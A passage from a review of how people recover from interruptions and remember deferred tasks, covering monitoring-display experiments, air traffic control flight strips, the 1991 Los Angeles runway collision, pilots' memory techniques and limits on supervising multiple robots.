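The same few seconds therefore help a person more when they have a reason to memorise something. This may partly explain why seeing the tank game during a warning helped so little, since players knew that the fuel, ammunition and distances would be on the screen when they came back.

### When the situation changes during the absence

A marker of the last action is enough when the work stays as the person left it, as with a baker's bowl of dough. But when an air defence operator looks away for two minutes, she comes back to aircraft that have moved, turned or newly appeared, and she can know which one she last checked without knowing which now needs attention.

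*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared five displays for people resuming a monitoring task after an interruption. The 35 participants watched a map with about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft descending suddenly or coming within 50 miles of their ship. Five times in each 15-minute scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

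| Display | Help with changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | None | 23 seconds to report a change that occurred during an interruption |
| Instant replay | Replays the time since the last interruption began, at 20 times normal speed | 32 seconds, and participants reported only half of these changes |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles on changed aircraft, during the replay only | Fewer missed changes than with the map or plain replay |
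| Markers | Red triangles that stay until the participant reports the change | Very few missed changes, but the most wrong reports |
| List of changes | A table with the time, the aircraft and what changed; selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map | 10 seconds, no missed changes and the fewest wrong reports |

Plain replay was worse than no help in an analysis that adjusted for how hard each change was to spot. A replay of a two-minute absence takes six seconds, and the viewer still has to spot the one aircraft among 50 that behaves differently. Participants nevertheless used replay more than 30 times per scenario, and their use did not decline from the first scenario to the last. The markers showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so participants often guessed.

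The list did better partly because of how the test was designed. The software caught every change that counted as significant, and each row named what participants had to report, so they could do well by copying from the table. Software used in real work would miss some changes and list others that do not matter. St. John and colleagues acknowledge that reliability is a concern. They were also developing the list themselves, and only about seven people used each display. The experiment is stronger evidence against plain replay than for any particular list.

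Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, thought that a better replay might succeed. They objected that the earlier tool did not highlight events, although one of its two versions did, and that users could not choose what to replay. Their display had a timeline with an icon for each event. Clicking an icon showed the map as it was at that moment, and one version could also replay a chosen period at about ten times normal speed.

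In a study by Scott and colleagues, nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes and left six times for a task of about two minutes in the next room. Some had no timeline, some had a timeline with icons only, and some had one with icons and animation. Recovery time did not differ reliably between the groups, but students with a timeline reported 90% of the events that occurred while they were away, compared with 75% for those without. Scott and colleagues also describe timeline users' decisions in simple situations as significantly more accurate, but the p-value was 0.102, above even the study's lenient threshold of 0.1.

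With so few students, only a very large effect could have been reliable. The comparison also put the timeline at a disadvantage, because every student had a message window that showed critical events in red, which amounts to a list of changes. The students' behavior and complaints are more useful. They relied on the icons for threats and targets, and several found the timeline cluttered with routine events. They also had difficulty relating past events to the present situation. In one case, a threat area on a drone's route had been drifting south while the student was away, so the better detour was to the north. The student needed the threat's history to work this out, because the map showed only its current position.

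### Interrupted voice conversations

Most of these experiments are about two decades old. In *Souffleur*, Wolter, Benjamin and Elmqvist (2026) studied people talking with an AI voice assistant on their phones. They compared an ordinary chat transcript with a display, also called Souffleur, that reduces the conversation to a stack of short topic headings, each with a line on what the person has decided or what is still open. The 48 participants planned something, such as a weekend away, or reflected on a hard week. Two to three and a half minutes into the conversation, a game of tic-tac-toe unexpectedly took over the screen for about a minute.

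Afterwards, people began to speak after a median of 2.9 seconds with the chat and 3.3 seconds with the topic display. The difference was not reliable (p = 0.71), but this does not show that the displays are equivalent, because only 39 participants resumed and had usable data. The true lag could plausibly be from about a third shorter to almost twice as long with the topic display than with the chat.

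Both groups had cues on the screen, so the study cannot show whether either set of cues was better than none. The transcript is already a strong cue, because its last lines hold the words spoken just before the game. People also had little to recall, since the conversations had a median of two topics. Only eight people mentioned the screen when they explained how they had resumed the conversation. Wolter and colleagues expect an overview to matter more after hours or days away, but neither they nor the earlier experimenters tested this.

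### Cues that prompt a return

In Wolter and colleagues' study, seven participants ended the conversation soon after the game without saying anything more. Six of them had the topic display. One said they finished because the option was available. Another participant was unsure how to go on because the conversation "was just paused". Some of the seven may have wanted to finish a paid study, but the display of past topics gave no signal to carry on.

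The best evidence on such signals comes from Dodhia and Dismukes, whose "End of interruption" message made students much more likely to go back, although it did not tell them which question they had reached. The blue dot in McDaniel and colleagues' experiment likewise carried no information about the task. A prompt can therefore work while giving little information, if it appears where the person is looking and when they can act. The red arrow in the tank game was specific, but it would have been useless to a player who had not reopened the game.

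A prompt also has to attract the attention of someone who is busy with something else, so it is itself an interruption if it comes too early. A bookmark doesn't have this problem because it can go unnoticed until the person needs it.

In St. John and colleagues' experiment, a list of changes marked each new change with a popping sound and a row describing it. But participants stayed at the same screen throughout, and the program ended every interruption for them, so the experiment does not show whether the sound would have brought back someone absorbed in other work.

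## Paper flight strips and other external memory in air traffic control

In most experiments on resumption cues, software put the cue on the screen, but air traffic controllers have long made their own cues with a pen and a strip of paper for each aircraft. These flight strips are a form of external memory because they hold information that the controller would otherwise have to keep in mind.

In *Is Paper Safer?*, Mackay describes four months with a team of controllers at Athis-Mons, near Paris, and then visits to other control rooms in France and the Netherlands. The Athis-Mons centre handles flights between airports. Usually two or three controllers share a desk. The radar controller talks to the pilots of up to 20 aircraft, while the planning controller organises incoming traffic and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. The radar screen shows where each aircraft is now, and the paper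 strips show what its pilot plans to do and what the controller has agreed to.

### Reading a strip

A printer produces the strip several minutes before the aircraft arrives. Mackay reproduces a strip from October 1997 for an Air France flight from Bordeaux to Paris Orly.

| On the strip | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Printed: flight number, radar code, aircraft type, speed, airports | Which aircraft this is and where it is going |
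| Printed: four radio beacons, with times from 13:13 to 13:31 | The planned route and the estimated time at each beacon |
| Handwritten: a circle around the code for Orly | The controller will hand the flight over to Orly for landing |
| Handwritten: a new altitude, underlined, and a downward arrow | The pilot has agreed to descend from 31,000 to 25,000 feet and is doing so |
| Handwritten: a "V" over the last beacon | The pilot may fly straight there and skip the two beacons in between |

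Most of these marks record what the controller has already agreed or done. Controllers also use the order and position of the strips to keep track of what remains to be done. At Athis-Mons each strip sits in a holder that slides up and down a metal column. Controllers place two strips side by side if the aircraft might come too close to each other. They can also push a strip left or right, so that it sticks out of the column, as a reminder that the flight needs attention.

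The planning controller also chooses where to put a new strip based on how much she needs to interrupt the radar controller. She keeps it out of his sight if it doesn't matter yet, moves it to the edge of his view if he should deal with it soon, and puts it on top of his other strips if it is urgent.

### A clearance that has to wait

Mackay mentions one deferred intention, to call a pilot in three minutes and authorise a direct route. In an invented example that combines practices Mackay describes, the pilot of the Orly flight asks to skip the two beacons while another aircraft is about to cross the shorter route. The radar controller decides to wait, puts the two strips side by side and pushes the Orly strip out of line. He then continues his usual round, checking each aircraft on the radar and then on its strip. Whenever he reaches the strip that sticks out, he looks at the radar to see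 whether the other aircraft has passed. Once it has, he calls the pilot, draws the "V" and pushes the strip back into line.

The displaced strip works as a reminder because the controller checks every strip anyway, so he will come across it without having to remember to look. It makes no sound and does not change when the three minutes are over. It shows only that something is unfinished, so he has to recall what that is, with help from the neighbouring strip and the missing "V".

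A colleague who takes over the desk can also see the displaced strip, but not an intention that the first controller kept only in his head. Relief controllers usually look over the strips and the radar for less than a minute before they start directing traffic, and most touch each strip. The previous controller stays nearby for about five minutes in case of a problem.

Strips contain the least information when controllers are busiest, because controllers write as little as possible when traffic becomes complex. Strips can also go missing. One student put a strip in his pocket when he was too busy to place it, then spent several uncomfortable seconds looking for it. Mackay notes that the aircraft still appears on the radar in such cases. This protects against forgetting the aircraft, but a controller could still forget a promise to its pilot.

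Mackay argues that paper strips have safety benefits that designers of new systems overlook. Her observations show how controllers use the strips, but she did not measure how often they forgot things or compare them with similar controllers who worked without strips.

### Does handling the strip help?

A strip could help a controller remember a flight because the information stays in view, or because writing on the strip and moving it strengthen the memory. Designers need to know which, because a computer can display the information without the controller handling anything. V. David Hopkin, a specialist in the human factors of air traffic control, argued in the late 1980s that the handling matters. He thought a controller who had moved a strip out of line himself was more likely to remember why. Laboratory psychology offers some support, since people generally remember their own actions better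 than what someone else did for them.

Psychologists who published together as O. U. Vortac tested this idea with instructors at the FAA's training academy. In a 1993 experiment by Vortac, Edwards, Fuller and Manning, some instructors used strips normally, while others had strips with less information that they could not write on or rearrange. According to *How Controllers Compensate for the Lack of Flight Progress Strips* (Albright, Truitt and colleagues, 1996), the restricted group recalled flights and flight data just as well. They were also better at remembering requests that they could not grant until an aircraft entered their airspace, and they granted more of these requests, sooner.

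That result counts against Hopkin, because these requests were deferred intentions, which a displaced strip should help controllers remember. But US controllers must also write down their instructions and any changes to the flight plan. The experiment removed this record-keeping along with any reminders the instructors might have made for themselves. The reminders may have helped, while the record-keeping may have taken up time and attention.

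Albright and colleagues then removed the strips entirely. Twenty controllers from the Atlanta center each worked two 25-minute simulations of a sector they knew, one with strips and one with only a notepad. They could still call up any aircraft's flight plan on a small screen.

| Average per controller | With strips | Without strips | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at the radar | 14.2 minutes | 19.0 minutes | Yes |
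| Flight plans called up | 5.8 | 22.4 | Yes |
| Time to grant a pilot's request | 24 seconds | 35 seconds | Yes |
| Requests ignored, out of nine | 0.70 | 0.35 | No |
| Actions still to do at the end | 18.9 | 17.0 | No |

Neither an expert's ratings of the controllers' work nor the controllers' own ratings of their workload differed reliably between the conditions. The controllers wrote little on the notepad, and 11 of the 20 said they preferred working that way, although on average they rated the strips as more useful.

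Albright and colleagues conclude that the benefit of not having to mark strips seems to outweigh the harm of losing them. The results support a narrower conclusion, that experienced controllers can manage one high-altitude sector without strips for 25 minutes if they can look up the same information. Unlike in the earlier experiment, pilots' requests generally did not have to wait, so this experiment was a weak test of prospective memory. Its closest measure of prospective memory was the number of ignored requests, about 14 with strips and 7 without, but controllers may have ignored some on purpose. The expert who rated the controllers watched them work, so she could see whether they had strips.

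Later field research suggests a benefit that these experiments could have missed. For *When and Why Do Controllers Mark Flight Progress Strips?*, Durso, Batsakes and colleagues had experts record about 220 hours of live traffic at five US centers. Controllers said that their most frequent and important marks helped them store information outside their heads and communicate with each other. Durso was one of the psychologists behind the Vortac name, so this finding did not come from a rival group. In the Atlanta simulation, several controllers remarked that they had no assistant to share the strips with, as they normally would.

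Together, the studies give more support for keeping flight information in view than for physically handling it. They don't show that controllers can work without a way to mark unfinished tasks.

### Electronic strips

Mackay saw an early replacement for paper strips at Maastricht, where the center had removed them from its simplest sectors and displayed the information on a monitor. In two days she saw only one person use the on-screen strips, a student taking his qualification test. The others said the strips were useless because they arranged themselves automatically. Controllers could not move a strip to show what came next if the computer controlled its position.

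Every controller at Maastricht wrote notes on a pad made from the backs of old strips. One said she did not always reread her notes, but that writing them helped her remember what she had decided. This agrees with Hopkin's view, though it is one person's impression. Maastricht also had easier traffic. Aircraft stayed in a sector for two to five minutes, compared with an average of at least 25 minutes around Paris, so Maastricht controllers had fewer intentions to remember for long.

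Huber, Gramlich and Grundgeiger (2020) report in *From Paper Flight Strips to Digital Strip Systems* that by 2020 digital strips had replaced paper in European centers that control lower airspace. They note that researchers in earlier field studies had expected the change to transform how controllers work. A digital system can avoid the problem at Maastricht if controllers can still move strips and mark them as unfinished. Different controllers may also need different functions. *Real-Time Use of Paper in Air Traffic Control Towers*, a study of ten US towers, found that controllers' marks and their reasons for making them varied with their position in the tower.

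### Remembering an exception in simulated control

The traffic display can also act as external memory. Wilson, Strickland and colleagues (2019) tested this with students in *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control* and included 70 of them in the analysis. The students accepted aircraft into a sector, kept them apart and handed them off as they left. An aircraft flashed when it was ready to be handed off, and the student normally clicked on it and pressed H.

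Once in each five-minute trial, the student received a message to use an arrow key instead of H for a particular aircraft. That aircraft flashed 37, 77 or 117 seconds later. In half the trials, a different sector replaced the display for 27 seconds during the wait, and the student had to control it. Wilson and colleagues also varied whether the interruption came 10 or 50 seconds after the message, and whether the aircraft flashed as soon as the interruption ended or 40 seconds later.

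Students pressed H by mistake more often after longer retention intervals. Interruptions had no detectable effect on errors or response times. Extra time just before or after an interruption also had no detectable effect, beyond that of lengthening the retention interval. The estimate for errors is fairly precise. An interruption could plausibly have lowered the odds of a mistake by about a fifth or raised them by about a quarter, but not doubled them. Even so, 70% of the students thought interruptions had made the deferred handoff harder than any other task.

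Holding the intention in mind also affected other work. Students took about 0.06 seconds longer over routine handoffs, which would hardly matter. They also detected only 82% of the aircraft conflicts that overlapped with the wait, compared with 88% of the others. The more a conflict overlapped with the wait, the more likely they were to miss it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that students were rehearsing the instruction or spending more time looking at the special aircraft.

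Wilson and colleagues credit the display for the students' resistance to interruption. The aircraft was still there when the original sector came back, and seeing it may have prompted students to start watching for the handoff again. Students may also have linked the instruction to the aircraft's place on the screen, so they did not have to hold it in mind throughout the interruption. But the aircraft was equally visible during the longer waits, when students forgot more. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the link between the aircraft and the instruction weakened with time. They did not vary the display, so both explanations remain untested.

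The flashing also made the task easier, which matters when applying the result outside the laboratory. The aircraft always flashed when it was time to act, so students didn't have to remember to act, only to do something unusual when they did, much like a pilot who must turn to an unusual heading. In an earlier experiment by Wilson and others, students had to deal with a conflict between aircraft as soon as they returned from an interruption, and the interruptions did slow them down and cause errors.

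### Los Angeles, 1991

A controller who tells an airplane to wait on a runway has a deferred intention, and there may be no alert to prompt the controller to act on it. On the evening of 1 February 1991, a USAir Boeing 737 landing at Los Angeles struck a SkyWest Metroliner, a small commuter airplane waiting on the runway to take off. All 12 people on the Metroliner and 22 of the 95 on the Boeing died. The NTSB's *Runway Collision of USAir Flight 1493, Boeing 737 and Skywest Flight 5569* (1991) uses the radio recordings to reconstruct the tower controller's last few minutes before the collision.

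| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:04:44 pm | The controller tells SkyWest to move onto the runway at an intersection and wait, because other traffic will cross farther along |
| 6:05:16 | She clears Wings West 5006 to cross, after a delay because its crew had left her frequency, and mentions that traffic is holding on the runway |
| 6:05:53 | She clears USAir to land on the same runway |
| 6:06:08 | Wings West 5072, another Metroliner, reports that it is ready for take-off, but she has no strip for it |
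| 6:06:30 | She checks whether its crew has received a radar code; a search finds the strip at another desk |
| About 6:07 | USAir lands and hits SkyWest |

At 6:05:16 the controller still knew that a SkyWest airplane was on the runway. Thirty-seven seconds later she cleared another airplane to land on it. The NTSB believes she forgot the SkyWest flight while she was preoccupied with Wings West 5006, whose crew she had called repeatedly. After reaching them, she addressed them by the call sign of a flight she had sent to the other side of the airport more than four minutes earlier.

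The report also blames her "untimely search" for the strip of Wings West 5072. The search cannot explain the clearance, because that crew did not call until 15 seconds after she had cleared USAir to land. But it may have kept her from correcting the clearance. About a minute passed between the clearance and the collision, and she spent part of it looking for the strip instead of scanning the runway.

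The missing strip could have mattered before the search for it did. SkyWest's strip was at the controller's desk, and Wings West 5072, also a Metroliner, was on a taxiway in front of the tower. The NTSB (1991) concluded that she mistook it for SkyWest. With one Metroliner strip and one Metroliner in view, the two seemed to match. A second strip would have shown that there was another airplane to account for. This explains the landing clearance only if she made the mistake before 6:05:53, but the report's analysis discusses the mistake after the call at 6:06:08. The recordings are therefore stronger evidence for the finding that she forgot SkyWest than for this explanation of why she didn't notice her error.

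A change in procedure had made the strips less useful. National standards required the ground controller, who directs taxiing aircraft, to handle each strip and mark any unusual departure point. To reduce that controller's workload, Los Angeles had stopped sending strips through the ground desk. The tower controller therefore had to find each strip and work out the airplane's position herself. The NTSB thought a ground controller who needed the missing strip would have discovered the problem in time.

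Looking out of the window was not much help because it was dark, the intersection was about 3,900 feet from the tower, and lights on a terminal caused glare.

The NTSB put the main blame on the tower's management and the FAA for leaving safety to one person's memory. But it also treated the controller as atypical in some ways. Six weeks earlier, a supervisor had noted that she lost awareness of the separation between aircraft and used a wrong call sign.

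### Memory aids for an occupied runway

The Los Angeles tower had a radar that showed aircraft on the ground, but the display at the controller's desk was out of service. The NTSB doubted that a working display would have prevented the accident. A controller who had forgotten the SkyWest aircraft, or thought it was on the taxiway, would have had no particular reason to look at that intersection on the screen. A display that controllers have to consult can confirm a suspicion, but it may not remind them of an aircraft they have forgotten.

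An automatic alert could warn a controller who did not suspect a problem. The NTSB noted that radar controllers already had warnings of conflicts between aircraft in the air, while tower controllers relied almost entirely on their eyes, ears and memory. The FAA was developing software to give tower controllers visual and audible alerts, but technical problems had threatened to delay it. Until such systems were available, the NTSB wanted towers to insist that controllers mark strips and pass them on, and to add a second controller when traffic required it.

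The FAA's first response reduced what controllers had to remember. From 16 February 1991, they could no longer tell an airplane to wait on the runway at an intersection between sunset and sunrise, or whenever they could not see the intersection from the tower.

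## What operators can do to protect a deferred intention

After the Los Angeles collision, the FAA banned some of the clearances that depended on a controller's memory. Operators cannot change the rules during a shift, so they have to rely on smaller measures. Dismukes wrote in 2010 that few studies had examined how well such measures work. The table shows how strong the evidence is for eight of these measures.

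| Measure | When it applies | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse interruptions in critical phases | Before the alert | Useful information may come late | Tested in operational work, with mixed results |
| Tie the task to a habit | Long before the task | Practice, and a separate habit for each task | Expert advice |
| Finish the step first | Interruption lag | Someone has to wait | Tested in the laboratory |
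| Pause to state what remains | Interruption lag | A few seconds | Tested in the laboratory |
| Form an if-then plan | When deferring the task | Some thought | Tested in everyday life and the laboratory, with mixed results |
| Put an object in the way | When leaving the task | Needs a suitable object and place | Expert advice |
| Ask a colleague to remind | When leaving the task | The colleague has more to remember | Expert advice, with some support from cockpit observation |
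| Restart the checklist | On return | Time | Expert advice |

### What experienced pilots suggest

Pilots have worked out many techniques of their own. *The Challenges of Managing Concurrent and Deferred Tasks*, by Dismukes, Loukopoulos and Jobe, reports two questionnaires about them. In one, 26 airline pilots averaging more than 10,000 flying hours read descriptions of real incidents and suggested how the crews could have avoided their mistakes. They suggested 17 techniques for two incidents in which a crew forgot something it had meant to do. Six tied the action to a habit, three created a reminder, three reduced the workload and two involved doing the task immediately. The rest included repeating instructions aloud. The usual airline courses on teamwork and workload taught none of the 17.

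In the other questionnaire, 115 pilots from six airlines rated the techniques from 1 (low) to 5 (high). One incident involved a fast approach in bad weather. The controller told the crew to call the tower when they reached a certain radio beacon, but they forgot and landed without clearance. The table shows seven of the 11 techniques for this incident.

| Technique | Effectiveness | Practicality | Agreement on effectiveness |
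|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the wheel-well light on receiving clearance, and check the switch before landing | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.43 |
| Keep the workload down, for example by telling the controller that the crew cannot keep the speed up | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.51 |
| Repeat the instruction aloud to the other pilot | 3.7 | 3.8 | 0.45 |
| Hold the checklist or microphone until calling | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.48 |
| Refuse to call the landing checklist complete without clearance | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.18 |
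| Call the tower early | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.05 |
| Write the instruction down | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.01 |

Pilots disagreed almost completely about writing the instruction down. Their agreement score was close to 0, where 1 means every pilot gave the same rating and 0 means the ratings were spread evenly over the scale. A note can preserve the wording of the instruction, but a pilot who is busy landing may not look at it when passing the beacon.

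These are opinions about techniques described on paper, mostly from instructors and pilots who examine other pilots. Nobody measured whether pilots who used the techniques forgot less often. Because agreement was moderate at best, Dismukes and colleagues hesitated to recommend any technique before testing it in the laboratory and the simulator.

### Finishing the step and pausing

A person who finishes the current step before responding has no half-done step to remember. Dismukes cites studies in which people found it easier to switch tasks after completing a subtask than in the middle of one. Bailey and Konstan likewise found fewer errors when interruptions came between tasks, but in their experiment the computer controlled the timing. A person who chooses to finish first must remember the interruption for those few seconds. Some interruptions, such as a cardiac arrest, cannot wait.

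McDaniel and Einstein are stricter about very important intentions and advise against postponing them if there is any way to avoid it. Calling the tower early would have followed this advice, but it would have meant ignoring the controller's instruction.

If the person has to leave, a pause gives them time to think about what remains and when they will do it. Dodhia and Dismukes tested this most directly. Their four-second pause before the interrupting task made students more likely to go back to the original task, but the computer imposed it. Students in the basic version were also free to stop and think before answering the first interrupting question, and they still forgot to go back about half the time. Being able to pause is therefore not enough, because people also have to think of pausing just as something else demands their attention.

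Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt (1998), in an article for pilots, describe a routine that Sumwalt used himself. He remembered it with the phrase "Interruptions Always Distract", whose initials stand for identify, ask and decide. The pilot identifies the interruption when it occurs, asks "What was I doing before I was interrupted?" as soon as it is over, and decides how to get back on track. This requires the pilot to notice that the interruption has ended, which the students Dodhia and Dismukes tested often failed to do. The routine may still help if a pilot practises it until it becomes automatic, but the article lists it among its more speculative suggestions.

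### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer developed a technique called the implementation intention. The person decides exactly when and where to act, then links that situation to the action by imagining it and repeating the plan. For the baker, the plan might be "If I put the phone down, I will go to the bowl and add the salt." A plan can also replace a time with an event. A controller who means to call a pilot in three minutes could instead plan to call when another aircraft has crossed the route.

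According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When We Forget to Remember*, such plans have improved performance by two to four times in tasks such as exercising, taking medicine and doing homework. These everyday tasks don't test memory alone, because a person who does not exercise may have remembered and decided not to. Operators usually want to finish the interrupted task, so a plan that works partly by strengthening motivation may help them less.

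In *Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid*, Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues found that neither if-then plans nor deliberate rehearsal reduced forgetting when participants had to wait 5 to 40 seconds before acting. These short delays and quickly changing tasks are closer to cockpit work than a plan to exercise is. However, the instructions already told participants what to do and when, so a plan could add little. Other laboratory experiments cited by Holbrook and Dismukes did find a benefit.

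People seldom make such plans unprompted. In *Prospective Memory in Everyday Tasks*, Holbrook and Dismukes had eight people with graduate training in psychology keep a diary of their intentions for a week. The participants recorded 69 intentions and carried out 29 of them on time.

| How much the person planned | Intentions | Carried out on time |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed they would remember | 16 | 2 (13%) |
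| Made a mental note | 24 | 10 (42%) |
| Thought about how or where, but not exactly when | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| Planned how, where and when | 12 | 7 (58%) |

The largest difference is between giving the intention no thought and giving it some. Complete plans did no better than partial ones, though the numbers are too small to show that the two are equally good. Planning may not have caused the successes, because people planned more for intentions they considered important, and importance might help them remember in other ways. Participants also chose which intentions to record in the diary, so the percentages are not general rates of forgetting.

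### Objects and other reminders

An object works best as a reminder if the person cannot continue without dealing with it. Dismukes describes pilots who suspend a checklist and put it between the throttle levers, so that they cannot advance the throttles for take-off without seeing it. The method takes almost no effort, but a pilot has to know that the checklist is unfinished. It would not have helped at Detroit, where the crew never started the taxi checklist.

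Many pilots instead keep a thumb on the last item they completed. This marks their place and reminds them that they have stopped, but they lose both benefits if they need that hand for something else. Dismukes and his colleagues report no cockpit tests of these expert practices. In the closest laboratory study, *Delaying Execution of Intentions*, McDaniel, Einstein and colleagues (2004) found that a blue dot on the screen undid the harm from an interruption.

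Reminders fail if people do not see them at the right time or no longer notice them. A friend of Dismukes leaned a book bag against the door she normally used, then left by another door. Dismukes stuck a note to his computer screen to remind himself not to switch the computer off on Tuesday. By Tuesday he was so used to the note that he switched it off anyway.

The diary suggests that people set themselves too few reminders. They made none for 40 of the 69 intentions. They failed to carry out 40 intentions on time, and about 25 of those had no reminder. But even with a reminder, people carried out only 48% of their intentions on time, compared with 38% without one. After a failure, their own reminder belatedly prompted them in only two cases, while something they came across by chance did so in 17.

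People may also set reminders they do not need, and every extra note on a screen makes the others easier to overlook. The diary cannot show whether a reminder was needed, because someone who remembered with it might have remembered without it. To find out, an experimenter would have to measure how well the same people remember with and without reminders, then let them choose whether to use them.

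### Habits

Turning on the wheel-well light was one of the two techniques pilots rated highest. A pilot who always turns it on after receiving landing clearance, and always checks the switch before landing, no longer has to remember the clearance, because the switch position shows whether the crew has been cleared to land. Dismukes and colleagues consider such habits potentially effective, but each takes considerable effort to form and protects only one action.

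Pilots can also attach an action to something they already do. Crews in the United States reset their altimeters when they pass 18,000 feet. In 13 of the 107 incident reports that Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt analysed, the crew forgot to do this. Some pilots reset the altimeters when they make a passenger announcement and turn on the seat belt sign, but a pilot who skips the announcement also loses the cue to reset them.

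Repetition can also lead people to carry out an intention twice. Dismukes describes an experiment in which people had to press a key once during each of 11 tasks. Double presses became more common in the later tasks, apparently because people confused the current task with earlier ones. A nurse who gives the same medicine every morning could make the same mistake. A habit is therefore safer if it leaves a visible result, as it does with the light switch or with a pill box that has a compartment for each dose.

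### Colleagues and checklists

A colleague can notice an omission that the person who forgot cannot. When pilots failed to call for a checklist during Berman's observation flights, the other pilot usually suggested it. Nobody had asked for those reminders, so the observations do not test the effect of asking. Asking might still help, because Dismukes and Berman found that first officers pointed out few of their captains' deviations. A captain who says "Remind me about the flaps" makes it easier for the first officer to speak up. However, the first officer then has a deferred intention too, and each pilot may rely on the other to remember.

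A crew that loses its place in a checklist can start again from the top. This prevents sequence errors because the crew no longer needs to know where it stopped. Restarting takes little time on a list of 13 items but much longer on a preflight flow of more than 50. A longer procedure also leaves more time for another interruption, and a pilot reading an item for the second time may answer from memory instead of looking. Restarting is suitable only for checks, because a nurse who restarts a procedure could pour a second dose. The argument is sound, but the laboratory studies of sequence errors did not test it.

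### Refusing interruptions in critical phases

Preventing an interruption protects the person's place in the task as well as the intention to return to it. US airline crews must follow the sterile cockpit rule, which bans non-essential activities and conversation during taxi, take-off and landing, and in most other flight below 10,000 feet. The Flight Safety Foundation (2000) says that following the rule can reduce interruptions. It also advises crews to schedule tasks whose timing they control, such as starting a checklist, for periods that are usually quiet, because they cannot choose when a controller or flight attendant will call.

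The rule may allow most of the interruptions that cause trouble. Crews blamed some form of communication in 68 of the 107 incidents, and most of the discussions concerned the flight, though many could have waited. Dismukes, Young and Sumwalt therefore recommend stricter limits than the rule. They want both pilots to stop programming the flight computer and talking to the company by radio as they approach an active runway, and to suspend even relevant conversation shortly before levelling off or turning, unless it is extremely urgent.

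The closest tests of protected periods are the two randomised hospital trials in which nurses wore vests. Results for interruptions were mixed, and neither trial showed a reduction in errors.

### Does personal technique shift the blame?

A list of techniques can make it easier to blame the person who forgot. If a pilot could have paused, planned or placed the checklist between the levers, an employer may treat the lapse as a failure to take precautions. Pilots already tend to blame themselves. Dismukes describes many incident reports in which an experienced captain cannot understand the lapse and promises to be more vigilant, but this promise leaves the conditions that caused the lapse unchanged.

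*When We Forget to Remember*, from the Association for Psychological Science, summarises the recommendations in Dismukes's 2012 review, *Prospective Memory in Workplace and Everyday Situations*. Besides checklists and if-then plans, he recommends using external memory aids, creating conspicuous reminders, linking tasks to existing habits, doing crucial tasks immediately and avoiding multitasking when one of the tasks is critical. He argues that organisations should support these measures "rather than blaming individuals".

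Organizations have to do more than hand out the list. In his 2010 review, Dismukes asks specialists to find out where people in a particular workplace forget things, then change procedures so that less depends on memory. For example, he thinks crews should set the flaps right after starting the engines, not while taxiing. He also wants alerts for unfinished tasks and training on when people are most likely to forget. *Managing Interruptions and Distractions*, a guide for aircraft operators, also calls for action by companies as well as individuals, including training crews to judge when an interruption is warranted.

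This answers the objection only where organisations change their procedures too. If an airline teaches pilots to pause but still has them set the flaps at the busiest point of the taxi, it is relying on memory for the hardest part. The evidence that organisational changes work is also incomplete. NASA's *Attention Management and Prospective Memory* credits its research with making flying safer, but gives no figures. Dismukes cites a study in which deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%, when hospitals introduced checklists. The study did not report which errors became rarer, so a reduction in forgotten steps may account for only part of the improvement.

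Organisations can also make memory aids acceptable. Dismukes reports that some clinicians regard using them as an admission of inadequate skill. A surgeon who is the only one using a checklist may worry about looking forgetful, but not if everyone in the operating theatre has to use one.

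## One person supervising several machines

A person who supervises several robots or drones repeatedly leaves each one and comes back to it. Each added machine means more returns to remember, so limiting the number of machines is one way to prevent forgotten returns. Robotics researchers developed a simple estimate of that limit in the early 2000s.

### The estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with a robot that drives in whatever direction its user sets until it meets an obstacle and stops. The longer the user ignores such a robot, the less effective it is on average. Its neglect time is how long it works acceptably without its user's attention. The interaction time is how long the user then needs to get it working properly again. For identical machines that work independently of one another, the estimate is

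machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The division gives the number of other machines the person can attend to while one works alone, and the 1 is that machine.

Suppose a machine runs for 12 minutes and then needs a decision that takes 2 minutes. The supervisor first spends 1 minute working out what the machine has been doing. The interaction time is 3 minutes, so the limit is 12/3 + 1 = 5 machines. If working out what the machine has been doing takes 3 minutes instead of 1, the interaction time is 5 minutes and the limit falls to 12/5 + 1 = 3.4. To bring the limit back to 5, each machine would have to run alone for 20 minutes.

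Besides reorienting, the supervisor has to choose which machine to attend to, plan what it should do and give the command. Olsen and Goodrich think reorientation is probably the main limit on how many robots one person can supervise, however capable the robots are. They did not measure this, but they argue that a user who switches to a robot's camera sees what is in front of it and has to remember or search for what is beside and behind it. If the robots differ, the user also has to recall what each one can do. Software can choose the next robot for the user, but reorientation may then take longer because the user does not know why the software chose it. The change lists and timelines that St. John's and Scott's groups tested were attempts to shorten reorientation.

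A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. A designer can lengthen it just by making the robot slower or by having it accept elaborate instructions that take the user much longer to write.

### Counting the robots people can keep busy

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the estimate with simulated robots searching a maze for ten targets. "Fan-out" is their term for the number of robots one person can control. They gave each participant 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and measured how many were moving on average. Some paid students in the early tests made little effort, so the researchers switched to races for cash prizes between eight people.

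| Type of robot | Average number moving, 35% obstacles | Average number moving, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.11 | 9.09 |

The controls were the same for all three robots, so the differences came from the robots and the maze. A figure for how many machines one person can supervise therefore means little without a description of the task.

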